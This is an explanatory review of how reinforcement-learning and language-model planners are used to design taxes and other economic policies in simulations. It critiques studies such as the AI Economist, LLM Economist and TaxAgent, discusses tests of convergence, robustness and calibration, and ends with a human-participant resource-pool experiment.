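The clearest sign of a training problem is that the agents' income and labour fall towards zero and stay there. This usually happens because labour costs or taxes rose before the agents had learned to earn. If the agents are working but welfare stays flat after the planner's taxes stop being random, the planner may have started learning too soon.

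A welfare score that jumps and then sinks suggests that the planner is changing taxes faster than the agents can adapt. The tax rise in the first example followed the same pattern, bringing in 30 coins at first and 24 later. The welfare score for Yang, Wang and colleagues' planner also jumped and then sank early in training.

Some failures show up only when researchers compare runs. If two runs with the same map and objective end with tax schedules as different as those from different maps, at least one has probably not converged. Averages can also hide a breakdown. Guo and colleagues end a run early if capital, household wealth, inequality or the numbers themselves go out of bounds, and they report how long each economy lasted. Without those durations, the method with the highest output for five governments would look best, although its economies lasted 24 years less on average than those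 of the method with the lowest output.

The most direct test is to freeze the policy and let new agents learn under it, as Balaguer and colleagues did for each of their planners. If welfare falls as the new agents improve, the planner's score had depended on agents that had not finished learning. A steady score during training is not enough, because the score would also be steady if the worker never worked and the planner taxed at 100 per cent.

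## Using language models as taxpayers and as planners

The AI Economist's agents start with no knowledge of houses or taxes, and training them takes more than a billion steps. Language models have already learned about jobs, prices and taxes from their training text, so researchers can describe a worker's situation in words and ask the model how many hours the worker would choose. A language model can also act as the planner, using a record of past tax schedules and their scores to propose the next one to try.

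One language model can play everyone in the simulation because the differences between workers come from their prompts. The model stays the same throughout, but its answers change as the history in each prompt grows. Researchers call this in-context reinforcement learning.

### A hundred workers and one model

Karten and colleagues use Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta, for all 100 workers and for the planner. They draw each worker's skill from a distribution that matches incomes in the US Census Bureau's 2023 American Community Survey. At each step, a worker is given its recent income, tax rate and rebate, and outputs its weekly hours, from 0 to 100. Its income is its skill times its hours.

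The personas also draw on the survey, but the program samples characteristics such as age and occupation separately. If a tenth of people were retired and a tenth were under 25, sampling these separately would make one persona in a hundred a retiree under 25. Karten and colleagues acknowledge that the personas reproduce correlations between characteristics only approximately.

The program also guides the workers by calculating their utility from a formula and telling them which way to adjust their hours. In one sample prompt, it tells a worker that working less lowered its utility, so its hours must rise above 10. A worker that follows these instructions will approach the hours that maximize its utility under the formula, whatever attitude to work its persona describes. The persona matters mainly in the version with a dissatisfaction penalty.

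The planner's loop has four steps:

1. At the start of a tax year, the planner receives the distribution of incomes and utilities, recent welfare scores and the best schedule so far.
2. It replies with a change to the rate in each of the seven US tax brackets, of at most 20 percentage points.
3. The program applies the new rates, and the workers adjust their hours.
4. The program records the resulting welfare, and the best results go into later prompts.

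Early prompts tell the planner to explore different tax rates, and later ones tell it to settle on the best it has found. The planner reached 84.9 per cent of the optimal welfare score with both instructions, 77.9 per cent without the instruction to explore, and 63.0 per cent without the instruction to settle.

The length of the tax year mattered just as much. The number of tax years in this table is the total number of steps divided by that length.

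| Steps per tax year | Total steps | Tax years | Share of optimal welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 310 | 39 | 62.3% |
| 16 | 600 | 38 | 64.9% |
| 64 | 2,000 | 31 | 84.9% |
| 128 | 6,000 | 47 | 90.0% |
| 256 | 6,000 | 23 | 90.0% |

Workers took about 120 steps to settle after a change in rates. With shorter years, the planner evaluated each schedule before workers had settled, as in the one-worker example. The number of attempts doesn't explain the pattern, since the planner with the longest years had the fewest attempts and tied for the best result.

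These planners tried fewer than 50 schedules each, whereas the AI Economist trained for ten million tax years. Each step is also slower because the language model has to generate an answer for every worker. At the speed Karten and colleagues report for 100 workers, 6,000 steps take almost seven hours.

Replacing Llama with GPT-4o, a stronger model, also helped, bringing the simulation to 98.2 per cent of the optimum. If GPT-4o was used for both the workers and the planner, some of that gain may have come from workers finding their best hours more reliably.

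### Did the planner beat the Saez tax?

In the paper's results, the planner's policies produce lower welfare than Saez solutions, contrary to the claim in the abstract that they improve it. With seven brackets and workers who could be dissatisfied, the planner's schedule scored 93 per cent above the US federal rates, while a tuned Saez schedule scored 114 per cent above them, or about 11 per cent higher than the planner's. The Saez schedule also scored higher in a simpler case with three brackets and no dissatisfaction.

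Neither comparison was fair, though. For seven brackets, the "Saez" schedule came from searching around the planner's own solution and keeping the rates with the highest welfare, so it could hardly do worse than the planner's. For three brackets, Karten and colleagues did use Saez's formula, but they estimated the elasticities from small changes to the planner's schedule. So the planner had missed better schedules close to its own, but we can't tell whether an independently calculated Saez schedule would have beaten it.

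Karten and colleagues argue that the formula needs such a starting point because elasticities change with tax rates. An economist could test the theory more fairly by starting from the federal rates, estimating the elasticities, calculating new rates, and repeating the last two steps until the rates stopped changing.

The percentages are also hard to interpret. The score is the sum of u/z, which can rise when everyone earns less, and its percentage change depends on where utility is set to zero. A rise from 100 to 193 is 93 per cent, but if a different zero point added 100 to both figures, the same improvement would be 46.5 per cent. A 93 per cent rise therefore does not mean that the workers became nearly twice as well off.

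### Elections among three workers

In another version, the workers elect the planner at the end of each tax year. With three workers, two of them repeatedly elected each other. Their utilities stayed around 8,000, while the third worker's was roughly 6,000. Karten and colleagues present this as a "tyranny of the masses" that nobody programmed. But any two of three selfish voters can outvote the third, so the result doesn't require personas.

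With 100 workers, the planner changed almost every year. Welfare jumped when the winner happened to have a good schedule and drifted when the winner had a poor one.

Candidates write their own election platforms, which can promise policies that the simulation does not include. One sample platform offers a larger rebate for research and a change to a payroll tax credit, but the simulation has only an income tax and equal rebates. A worker could therefore vote for a benefit that the simulation cannot deliver.

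### Households that save, and agents that still learn

*TaxAgent* (Wang, Fang and colleagues, 2025) also uses language models for both the taxpayers and the planner, but its economy has savings, prices and unemployment. Each month, 50 households decide how willing they are to work and what share of their money to spend. Wages and prices rise when demand exceeds supply and fall when it doesn't. Every three months, each household's model reviews its earlier decisions.

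Over 120 simulated months, Wang and colleagues compared their planner with the federal tax, a Saez tax and no tax. They scored each by multiplying equality by productivity, which they measured as households' average wealth. The planner had no clear advantage over the other two taxes for the first 40 months but scored higher after that. Its equality score settled between 0.6 and 0.75, compared with 0.6 to 0.65 under the federal tax. Unemployment was between 2 and 5 per cent under all three taxes and above 10 per cent with no tax.

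The win over the Saez tax is doubtful, because the general formula that Wang and colleagues print for it is not the one Saez derived:

T′(z) = [(1 − G(z)) + e·z·g(z)] / [1 + e·g(z)]

Here G(z) is the share of people earning less than z, whereas in Saez's formula G is a welfare weight. A higher elasticity e also raises the rate at any income above one dollar, when it should lower it. For the lowest earners, G(z) is close to zero, so the printed formula gives a marginal rate of almost 100 per cent. Wang and colleagues blame the Saez tax's poor long-term results on its high rates for low earners. If the simulation used the printed formula, those rates may result from the error.

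*Large Legislative Models* (Gasztowtt, Smith and colleagues, 2024) uses a language model only as the planner. The agents are ordinary reinforcement learners, which adapt to each set of incentives before the planner receives the result. The planner's prompt describes the game and lists earlier incentives with their outcomes.

The experiments used three games. In Harvest, seven agents pick apples that grow back only if other apples remain nearby, and the planner taxes heavy picking. Clean Up, also with seven agents, is a version of the river-cleaning game. The five-agent Escape Room now has three levers, only one of which works in each run. The table gives the agents' total reward and, in brackets, the number of steps the planner needed to settle on its incentives.

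| Planner | Harvest | Clean Up | Escape Room |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 46.4 (36,000) | 35.6 (90,000) | 25.3 (32) |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 44.4 (51,000) | 39.2 (89,000) | 24.4 (34) |
| AI Economist | 44.7 (984,000) | 43.9 (2,465,000) | 23.5 (5,050) |

GPT-4o mini needed about a twenty-seventh as many steps as the AI Economist in the first two games, and less than a hundredth as many in the third. These counts exclude the time the agents spent adapting, but Gasztowtt and colleagues found the same overall pattern when they included it.

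In Clean Up, the best incentives pay agents heavily for cleaning, which earns nothing directly. The AI Economist raised this payment to about 2.75, while Gemini tended to stop near 2. Gasztowtt and colleagues found that the language models avoided extreme values and often made small adjustments to their earlier answers when a large change would have worked better. Both models also did worse in every game when the prompt didn't explain what the numbers were for. Much of their speed therefore comes from what they learned before the simulation, which may be less useful in an unfamiliar economy.

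The same study helps explain why the AI Economist outperformed the Saez tax in Gather-Trade-Build. Its lead could have come from yearly adjustments or from a better schedule. Gasztowtt and colleagues replaced all of the AI Economist planner's observations with a fixed list of ones, and over three runs it did as well as before. Since the planner could not respond to the economy without those observations, the advantage probably came from the schedule itself.

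### What a model aims for without a formula

Wang and colleagues prompt the planner to "build a society that you consider best" without giving it a welfare function. They see this as a strength, because nobody has to defend a contentious calculation of welfare. But they also report equality and productivity for recent months in the prompt, and they score the planner by the product of the two. Their values enter through the choice of what to report and how to score it, while the model decides how to trade equality against productivity.

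Shi, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Social Welfare Function Leaderboard*, tested how models make such trade-offs. A language model plays a mayor who assigns 50 tasks, mostly maths problems and factual questions, to 12 recipients. These are smaller language models of varying ability. The mayor's score is

(1 − Gini) × return on cost

where the Gini coefficient measures inequality in the number of tasks received, and the return is the number of correct answers divided by computing cost. The prompt asks for a "fair" and "efficient" allocation in so many words and reports both measures after every assignment, but doesn't say how much each one counts.

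Shi and colleagues tested 20 models on 63 sequences of tasks and compared them with simple rules.

| Who assigns the tasks | 1 − Gini | Return on cost | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3, the best model | 0.594 | 53.9 | 30.1 |
| GPT-5, the lowest-scoring model | 0.415 | 44.3 | 18.0 |
| Random choice | 0.817 | 33.8 | 27.6 |
| Rule favouring whoever has had the fewest tasks | 0.959 | 38.9 | 36.5 |
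| Rule favouring those with the highest return | 0.250 | 122.2 | 31.2 |

(The scores differ slightly from the products of the two columns, probably because they are averages over many sequences.)

Fifteen of the 20 models scored below random choice, and all 20 scored below both the fairness rule and the efficiency rule. Shi and colleagues conclude that most models are utilitarian, putting productivity ahead of equality. But a mayor who cared only about productivity would have had a higher return than any of the models, since the efficiency rule had a return of 122 and no model exceeded 70.

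Another finding suggests that poor judgement was part of the problem. The prompt lists each recipient's results on standard tests, and the lowest-scoring models tended to follow these results more closely than the best models did, even when recipients' performance in the game did not match them. They may have given up equality for an efficiency gain that did not occur. All 20 models date from 2025, and developers have since released newer ones, so the ranking is mainly of historical interest.

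Shi and colleagues' benchmark also treats work differently from the tax simulations, Gather-Trade-Build and the LLM Economist, where work lowers an agent's utility. In the benchmark, a recipient earns a commission for every task, successful or not, so each task counts as a benefit. Giving one agent most of the work would therefore favour that agent in the benchmark but could leave it worse off in the tax simulations. This makes the benchmark closer to sharing out contracts than to setting taxes.

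Other studies find different priorities. Cookson, Ebadian and Shah, in *Fairness Perceptions of Large Language Models*, report that several models tend to favour collective welfare over equal benefits, even when told to be fair. But Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026) found that most models choose equal splits when dividing money and are more averse to inequality than people are. In *Rare Diseases, Common Dilemmas* (2026), all 11 models tested on medical dilemmas put justice, most often as equal distribution, ahead of benefit to patients.

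Some of this disagreement may arise because equality lowers the total in some experiments but not in others. Splitting a fixed sum equally doesn't shrink it, whereas sharing tasks equally in Shi and colleagues' game means giving many of them to recipients who will fail. Wording also affects the models' choices. When Cook and colleagues hid the social context of a choice, the models moved towards maximising their own payoff. When Shi and colleagues threatened the mayor with penalties for inequality, its fairness score rose by 0.08 on average and its return fell by about 6.

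The layout of a question may influence a model's answer. Benavides Cantos and Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *Social Policy of Large Language Models*, asked four models to divide the social budgets of Spain and Germany. On average, the models gave about 15 per cent to pensions and services for older people, which take 40 to 45 per cent of such budgets in Europe. They gave housing roughly four times its actual share.

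The prompt divided spending into 12 areas with 72 categories. Pensions and older people formed one area, with five categories. That area would get 8.3 per cent if money were split equally across areas, or 6.9 per cent if it were split equally across categories. GPT-4o gave it about 8 per cent in both countries. This could reflect a view that governments spend too much on older people, but spreading money evenly over the list would give a similar result.

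A designer who leaves the objective to a language model therefore can't assume that the objective will stay the same when the wording or the model changes. Supplying a formula lets others check what the planner was supposed to achieve, though it doesn't make the model good at maximising that formula.

### Do personas respond as people do?

Language models are attractive as taxpayers because a designer doesn't have to put everything that matters to a worker into a utility function. A persona can include worry about burnout or resentment of paperwork, and the model can explain its decisions in words. *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (2026) cites studies in which models show attitudes to risk and delay that are structured like people's.

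In *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs*, Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.4 and a broadly representative sample of Americans pairs of life stories and asked which life they would prefer. The model's choice predicted a person's choice better than another person's choice did.

This is good evidence that the model has learned what people commonly want, but a simulation also needs people with less common preferences. Suppose 70 per cent of people prefer life A and the rest prefer life B. A model that always picks A agrees with a random person 70 per cent of the time, while two random people agree only 58 per cent of the time (0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58). The model agrees with people more often than they agree with each other, but a hundred copies of it would all choose A.

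Personas should restore some of the missing variety, but recent models' answers are still less varied than people's. *Large Language Models Substantially Compress Well-Being Dispersion* (2026) compared six models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, with human survey respondents. The models' ratings of life satisfaction varied much less than people's, although they related to income in largely the same way. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) found that most leading models come closest to the same value profile, which lies outside the natural human range. A planner in a simulation with too little variety would seldom encounter the unusually unhappy or stubborn people who might make a tax fail.

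In *Fair Like Us?*, Han, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) asked language models and 150 people the same questions about sharing treasure among four pirates. The models matched individual people's answers 55 to 67 per cent of the time, whereas a coin toss would match about half of the yes-or-no answers. Newer and larger models did no better. GPT-5.6-Terra matched 61 per cent of answers, while the much smaller Phi-4 matched 67 per cent. Some people accepted swaps that helped another pirate at their own expense, but the models almost never did. When Han and colleagues trained two models on the human answers, the models mostly learned to give the most common answer.

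The models' explanations raise a further doubt, because Han and colleagues found that the reasons three models gave depended more on the question than on how the treasure was divided. The models tended to compare their share with a fair fraction of the total when asked whether it was acceptable, but to look at their own gain when asked whether they would swap. A worker persona might likewise give different reasons when asked whether its taxes are fair than when asked how many hours it will work. *TaxAgent* doesn't offer readable reasons, because its prompts tell both households and planner not to reveal their thinking.

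Tax planning depends most on how strongly agents respond to costs and rewards. *Outraged AI* (2025) let people and four language models pay to punish someone for an unfair split. People punished less as the price rose. The models punished more often than people did and were generally less sensitive to the price.

*EcoAgent-Bench* (2026) tested whether agents change how they work when their budget changes. In one set of tasks, the agent needed to buy a more expensive search, at a total cost of about 322 units. GPT-5.4 sensibly never bought it with a budget of 202, but bought it in only 3 of 115 cases with a budget of 644. The agents were answering questions, not playing workers, so the result is only indirect evidence of how language models would behave as taxpayers.

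Language models can also respond to inequality differently from people. Economists often describe these responses with two parameters, α for the dislike of having less than someone else and β for the dislike of having more. People usually have a higher α than β, but *Decision and Gender Biases in Large Language Models* (2025) estimated an α of 0.45 and a β of 0.54 for Google's Gemma model. A rich taxpayer simulated by such a model might accept redistribution more readily than a real one would.

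Some simulations match official statistics. *Position* (2026), a paper on predicting AI's effects on jobs, describes one with 8.4 million simulated New Yorkers. Its creators checked the population's overall behaviour against census and labour data. The paper says results are likely to be sensitive to prompts and personas, and it presents such simulations as a complement to existing methods. A simulation that matches current employment may still mispredict how many people would stop working after a tax rise.

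Errors in that response cause errors in the recommended tax. Suppose real top earners have an elasticity of 0.25 but simulated top earners have an elasticity of 0.1. With no welfare weight on the rich and a = 1.5, Saez's formula would give a top rate of 87 per cent instead of 73, and the government would collect about 9 per cent less from these earners than it could. In the LLM Economist, the elasticity comes largely from the utility formula and the hints in the prompts, so more lifelike personas would not necessarily correct it.

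## Testing a learned policy before relying on it

A planner can earn a high welfare score without having found a good policy. The simulated agents may still be adjusting to its rules, or the policies it beat may have been poor. Even an advantage over good policies can disappear when the agents or the economy change. It makes sense to check first whether the agents have finished adjusting, because the other results are unreliable if their behaviour is about to change.

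### Whether the agents have settled

Curry, Trott and colleagues (2022), in *Analyzing Micro-Founded General Equilibrium Models with Many Agents using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained a tax planner in an economy of 100 people and ten firms. Each step is a quarter of a year. People choose whom to work for, how many hours to work and what to buy. Firms set wages and prices. The planner taxes wages and profits and shares the revenue equally among the people. Prices need not balance supply and demand, so if a good runs short, everyone who ordered it gets the same fraction of their order.

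Curry and colleagues looked for profitable deviations in the trained economy by training one type of agent further (the people, the firms or the planner) while freezing the policies of the others. A large gain for that type would mean that the economy had not reached an equilibrium.

| Type trained further | Gain in the worst runs | Gain in most runs |
|---|---|---|
| People | under 3% | under 0.2% |
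| Firms | under 10% | under 5% |
| Planner | under 1% | under 0.1% |

Each percentage is the gain from further training as a share of how much that type's reward rose during the original training. If the firms' reward had risen by 1,000, for example, further training would have added less than 100. The same test showed much larger gains halfway through training, so it can detect an economy that hasn't settled.

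This test can still miss deviations by individuals, because all agents of a type share one network and change together. Suppose the four players in the common-fund game shared a network and each gave all their coins. Retraining them together couldn't raise their average above 16 coins, so the test would find no gain, even though any one player could gain 6 coins by keeping their money. Curry and colleagues acknowledge this limit. A stricter test would give one agent its own copy of the network and retrain only that copy. Even then, a small gain may only mean that retraining failed to find a better strategy.

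An economy can also settle in a bad state. Curry and colleagues ran one version in which firms could export goods and a closed version in which they could not. Most closed runs ended with very low wages and little work or production. These runs also passed the test, because no type could revive the economy alone. One closed run reached much higher welfare, so a better equilibrium existed, but training usually failed to find it.

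When economists know a model's solution, researchers can compare the agents' behavior with it. *JaxMARL-BC* (2026) does this for the Krusell–Smith economy, a standard model in which households save to protect themselves against unemployment and recessions. After training, it freezes the households' policy, runs a new simulation of 200 periods and compares averages from the last 50 with published results.

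### Whether the comparison was fair

Curry and colleagues report that their best learned taxes raised welfare by almost 15 per cent over the best fixed tax rate. A shorter version of the work, Curry, Trott and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Solutions in Large Economic Networks using Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, gives the gain as 15 per cent over "baselines", without mentioning that it comes from the best run. Welfare under the learned taxes ranged from 3,000 to 4,000 depending on the run, while the best fixed rate scored 3,160. At the lower end, a constant tax would have done better. (A score of 4,000 would be a gain of 27 per cent, so the published figures don't quite fit together.)

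Reporting only the best run can make a planner look better than it is. Suppose a planner is no better than its rival on average, but its scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of 5 per cent. The best of ten runs will then beat the rival by about 8 per cent on average. Researchers can avoid this by reporting the results for every random seed (the number that determines the chance events in a run). *JaxMARL-BC* uses ten seeds at each of 11 settings, for a total of 110 runs.

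The policies used for comparison also need the same information as the learned policy and the same freedom to change rates. Curry and colleagues' planner could adjust its tax rates in response to prices, wages and stocks of goods, but the taxes it was compared with were fixed. Its gain over them might come from reacting to events or from a better combination of taxes on wages and profits. Gasztowtt and colleagues separated these explanations for the AI Economist by replacing its observations with constants, and the same check would work for this planner.

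Some platforms make broader comparisons easier. *TaxAI* (2023), a simulator of a government and up to 10,000 households, compares two methods from economics with seven learning algorithms. *EconGym* (2025) includes governments that follow real policy data, use a Saez tax or learn their own policies. By contrast, *ADAGE* (Evans, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) tested learned taxes in a simulator based on *TaxAI* but compared them only with having no taxes. That comparison is weak evidence for the learned taxes if an ordinary tax would also have done better than no taxes.

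### Changing the taxpayers

A planner may also rely on details of the agents it trained with. Zhao, Trott and colleagues (2023), in *Learning to Play General-Sum Games against Multiple Boundedly Rational Agents*, tested this in Gather-Trade-Build by varying h, the curvature of the agents' utility. They scored planners by equality times productivity.

| Tax | h = 0.11 | h = 0.19 | h = 0.23 (used in training) | h = 0.27 |
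|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 527 | 427 | 326 | 162 |
| US federal | 637 | 497 | 335 | 150 |
| Saez | 597 | 487 | 381 | 189 |
| AI Economist | 628 | 515 | 386 | 123 |
| Zhao and colleagues' robust planner | 646 | 514 | 375 | 164 |

The AI Economist had the highest score with the agents it was trained with, but when h rose from 0.23 to 0.27, it did worse than having no taxes.

Such a small change can matter because many agents are close to the point where work stops being worthwhile. For example, suppose a builder with 100 coins can earn 10 more from a house that takes 2.5 units of labour. If we ignore the builder's share of the tax revenue, the tax needed to stop the work falls from about 27 per cent at h = 0.23 to 12 per cent at h = 0.27.

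Unfamiliar agents only partly explain the result. Zhao and colleagues also trained an AI Economist with agents whose h was 0.27, and it scored 137 with those same agents. It could have scored about 162 by setting every rate to zero, so its training had also failed.

Their own method, which an earlier version of the paper from 2021 called ERMAS, prepares the planner for agents that behave badly from its point of view. During training, each agent maximises

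(λu − W)/(1 + λ)

where u is the agent's own utility and W is the planner's score. When λ is large, the agent is almost entirely selfish. When it is small, the agent will sacrifice some utility to lower the planner's score. The method adjusts λ to limit how much utility each agent gives up.

A planner that assumes workers choose perfectly can lose substantial tax revenue to mistakes that the workers would barely notice. The worker in the earlier example earns 10 coins an hour and has a utility equal to after-tax income minus half the square of the hours worked. At a tax rate of 50 per cent, the best choice is five hours, which gives a utility of 12.5. Working four hours lowers utility by only 4 per cent, to 12, but cuts tax revenue by 20 per cent, from 25 coins to 20.

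At h = 0.27, Zhao and colleagues' planner scored 164 against 189 for the Saez tax, a gap larger than the margins of error. Their table therefore doesn't support their claim that the planner performs within the standard error of the best method for every type of agent. The paper's headline gain of 15 per cent matches the comparison with no taxes (375 against 326), but the Saez tax scored 381. The planner did avoid the AI Economist's collapse at h = 0.27, though its score with the original agents was about 3 per cent lower.

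Learned policies can be just as fragile in larger models. *Robust Policy Design in Agent-Based Simulators using Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (Agrawal, Dyer and colleagues, 2025) uses a simulated economy with households, firms, a government and a central bank. Small changes to the model made the policies perform noticeably worse. Training the policies against changes chosen to hurt their performance made them more robust, even to kinds of change not included in training.

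Varying the number of agents is also useful. A planner trained with four agents may learn to tax the one rich builder in its economy, which would prepare it poorly for a population with thousands of high earners. *JaxMARL-BC* repeats its check on the Krusell–Smith economy with 100,000 households instead of 200.

### Whether the simulation fits the data

Zheng and colleagues called for future simulations to be calibrated to real data, meaning adjusted until they reproduce what happened. *TaxAI* calibrates a Bewley–Aiyagari model, in which households save because they can't insure themselves against losing income.

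*Building a Foundation for Data-Driven, Interpretable, and Robust Policy Design* (Trott, Srinivasa and colleagues, 2021) describes a simulation of the Covid-19 pandemic in the United States. Its agents are the governments of the 50 states and Washington, D.C., which decide how strictly to restrict businesses and gatherings. The planner is the federal government, which can pay everyone up to about $55 a day. Stricter rules slow infection but raise unemployment, and federal payments soften the economic damage.

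Each government's welfare score is

W = αH + (1 − α)E

H is a health index based on deaths, and E is an economic index based on output. Trott and colleagues scaled both so that staying fully open gives H = 0 and E = 1, while the strictest possible rules give H = 1 and E = 0. The weight α sets how much health counts.

The researchers fitted the model to real records of restrictions, deaths, unemployment and federal payments up to November 2020. They used December's data to choose its settings, then compared its predictions with the records from January to April 2021. Testing on later data is a good way to detect a model that has merely memorised the data it was fitted to.

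| Share of variation that the model explains | 2020 | January–April 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Unemployment | 80% | 54% |
| Deaths | 39% | 35% |

The model predicted deaths almost as well on new data as on old data, but not very well on either. Its national totals followed the real trend more closely, so it is more credible for the country as a whole than for any one state.

The learned policies imposed stricter rules early than the actual policies did, and relaxed them sooner. In the simulation, they led to considerably fewer deaths but higher average unemployment. Federal welfare rose by 4.7 per cent, and 33 of the 51 state-level governments did better by their own scores. The planner paid out $35 billion on average, compared with $630 billion in reality. This helped the federal score, which counts the cost of borrowing, but left states with less money.

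The comparison favours the learned policies. Trott and colleagues trained them in a model fitted to the whole of 2020, then applied them from March of that year, when no governor knew how fast the virus would spread or how much each restriction would help. Trott and colleagues acknowledge this and say that the later data stand in for expert knowledge and experience.

They also tested what would happen if the model was wrong, by changing the effect of restrictions on infection by up to 15 per cent and the effect on unemployment by up to 50 per cent. The learned policies still beat the actual ones in most combinations, but not when both effects changed a lot. This kind of test covers errors in the model's numbers, but it can't show what difference travel between states would make, because the model doesn't include travel.

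### When a mistake looks like a value

Trott and colleagues had no direct measure of how much each state cared about health, so they inferred it from what the state did. They assumed that the best outcomes a state could reach lay on the curve

E = (1 − H)ˣ

and chose x so that the curve passed through the outcome of the state's actual policy. They then found the α for which that outcome was the best point on the curve.

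Suppose a state scored 0.5 for health and 0.7 for the economy, which gives x ≈ 0.51 and α ≈ 0.42. If bad management then wastes money, lowering the economic score to 0.6 and leaving the health score unchanged, α rises to about 0.47. The state now appears to care more about health, even though only its economic score changed.

Working out states' priorities after the fact is a problem because it assumes that every state did as well as it could, given its priorities. The study's main result contradicts that assumption, since the learned policies led to better outcomes for most states. Trott and colleagues stress that any real use should begin with governments stating their priorities.

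### The Lucas critique

A model can fit past data and still fail when policy changes, as Robert Lucas warned in 1976. Evans and colleagues paraphrase his conclusion as "any change in policy will invalidate the model".

Suppose the tax rate has always been 20 per cent and the worker who earns 10 coins an hour has always worked eight hours. A model that copies this habit predicts that a 50 per cent tax will raise 40 coins. But this worker would cut back to five hours, so the tax would raise only 25.

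Zheng and colleagues answer that their agents adapt to each new tax, which corrects the prediction of 40 coins. But the agents also need the right utility and options, and past data may not be enough to determine them. Suppose a second model also has the worker doing eight hours at a 20 per cent tax, but with an elasticity of 0.25 instead of 1. Under a 50 per cent tax, this worker cuts back only to about 7.1 hours, so the tax raises 36 coins. That is over 40 per cent more than the first model predicts, though both models fit the past data perfectly. Neither model lets the worker hide income, so both could be wrong.

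Tacchetti and colleagues reach a similar conclusion. They think simulations can provide evidence about untried policies, but that this evidence is only as good as the model's plausibility and its fit to data.

In the pandemic simulation, only the governments adapt. The public's response follows a fixed formula, so a given level of restriction always has the same effect on infection, however long it lasts. Trott and colleagues note that real people may comply less as they grow tired of the rules. The Lucas critique therefore applies to the part of the model that most affects deaths.

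Two other projects use data to make the agents more realistic. *Economic World Model* (2026) trains simulated households on survey data to match both what real households do and how their behaviour changes with economic conditions. It then holds that behaviour fixed while calibrating the rest of the economy. Matching the changes helps with Lucas's objection, but only for conditions similar to those in the survey. Evans and colleagues adjusted how rational their agents were. In a laboratory market, human traders had produced larger price swings than perfectly rational ones would, and the adjusted agents reproduced the overall distribution of prices. This evidence is only about trading, and someone who misjudges next month's price may still respond sensibly to a tax.

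### Separating facts from values

Even after a policy passes these tests, people may disagree about whether it is an improvement. Scoring it under several welfare functions helps show where they disagree. Suppose a learned tax would replace the current one in an economy of four people, where one coin counts as one unit of utility.

| | Current tax | Learned tax | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| First person | 20 | 26 | +6 |
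| Second person | 30 | 32 | +2 |
| Third person | 50 | 46 | −4 |
| Fourth person | 100 | 88 | −12 |
| **Sum** | 200 | 192 | −8 |
| **Geometric mean** | 41.6 | 42.8 | +1.2 |
| **Equality times productivity** | 113.3 | 125.3 | +12 |
| **Worst-off person** | 20 | 26 | +6 |

The top four rows are predictions, which better data could correct. The bottom four depend on those predictions and on a judgement about whose gains matter more. If the designer published only the score the planner was trained on, readers would not see that the total falls.

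The next step is to find where the ranking flips. With the Atkinson formula, the learned tax is better when the inequality parameter ε is above about 0.6. The answers in Layard and Oparina's British survey imply values on both sides of this threshold, so people have reason to disagree about which tax is better. Far fewer people would have reason to disagree if the threshold were 0.1 or 5.

Errors in the predictions change the value of ε at which the flip occurs. If the first person gained only 3 coins instead of 6, the learned tax would be better only when ε was above about 1.04. Someone with an ε of 0.8 would then prefer the other tax, even though their values hadn't changed. The flip is therefore worth recalculating for each plausible version of the simulation.

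The same calculation works for health and output. Suppose one pandemic policy scores 0.6 for health and 0.7 for the economy, and another scores 0.5 and 0.78. The first is better when α is above about 0.44. This threshold falls between the weights inferred for the well-run state (0.42) and the badly run state (0.47), so the waste in the badly run state would be enough to change which policy the method recommends.

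Cross-scoring can also expose bad training. If researchers train one planner for each welfare function, each planner should score highest on its own function. If the planner trained to maximise the sum of utilities achieves a lower sum than one trained for equality, it was trained badly, regardless of which welfare function is ethically right.

Trott and colleagues tried different weights, but they retrained their planner for each one and compared it with the same actual policies. This gave the planner an advantage, because governments had not chosen those policies with the new weights in mind. Scoring the original learned policies under the new weights too would have shown how much the improvement depended on retraining. The results do show how much one value judgement can matter, since quadrupling the federal government's weight on health relative to the economy raised average payments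 from $35 billion to $4.4 trillion.

The simulation can show gains and losses by state but not by person, because it assumes that the virus, unemployment and restrictions affect everyone in the same way. A state's score could rise while waiters lost their jobs and office workers kept theirs, and the results would not show that difference.

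## Bringing in human participants and their votes

Simulated taxpayers can respond to a policy only in ways that their designers or their training data allow. To see how people respond, researchers at Google DeepMind put learned planners in charge of small economic games played for real money. The planner maximised the players' total earnings in one game and the players' votes for its rules in another.

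### A pool that four players can exhaust

In *Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour* (Koster, Pîslar and colleagues, 2025), the planner manages a pool that starts with 200 coins and can never hold more. In each round, the planner offers some of the pool to each of four players. Each player keeps part of the offer as earnings and returns the rest, and the pool receives 1.4 coins for every coin returned. Once the pool is empty, it stays empty.

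The pool lasts indefinitely if everyone keeps about 29 per cent of each offer. If each player receives 50 coins, keeps 14.3 and returns 35.7, the pool gets back 4 × 35.7 × 1.4 = 200. The group then earns 57 coins a round, or almost 2,300 over 40 rounds. If everyone keeps everything in the first round, the group earns 200 and the game ends.

If one player keeps all 50 coins once, that player gains 35.7 coins and the pool falls to 150. If the planner always makes equal offers and everyone then goes back to keeping 29 per cent, the player loses only 3.6 coins a round, so it takes ten rounds to cancel the gain. If offers are proportional to what each player returned in the previous round, the player receives nothing from then on and loses 14.3 coins a round, which cancels the gain in the third round. But this punishment is permanent, because a player who receives no coins has none to return.

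In the first experiment, 40 groups played under each of four rules. The mixed rule was an average of equal and proportional offers.

| Rule | Games that lasted 40 rounds with at least one active player | Games that lasted with all four active | Gini coefficient of earnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal offers | 5% | 5% | about 0.1 |
| Mixed | 30% | 30% | about 0.1 |
| Proportional offers | 60% | none | just under 0.4 |
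| Learned planner | 65% | 55% of those that lasted | just over 0.2 |

Total earnings under the learned planner were about 150 per cent higher than under proportional offers, the best of the other three, and the Gini coefficient was lower. Equal and mixed offers had even lower Gini coefficients, but mostly because the pool collapsed and left everyone with little.

### Training on imitations of people

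The planner had trained on imitation players, neural networks that copy human behaviour. Koster and colleagues recorded 537 games under various rules and trained a network to predict how much a player would return, given the current offers, the previous round's returns and the size of the pool. Unlike the agents in the AI Economist, these players have no utility function, so nobody had to specify what people want from the game or how patient they are.

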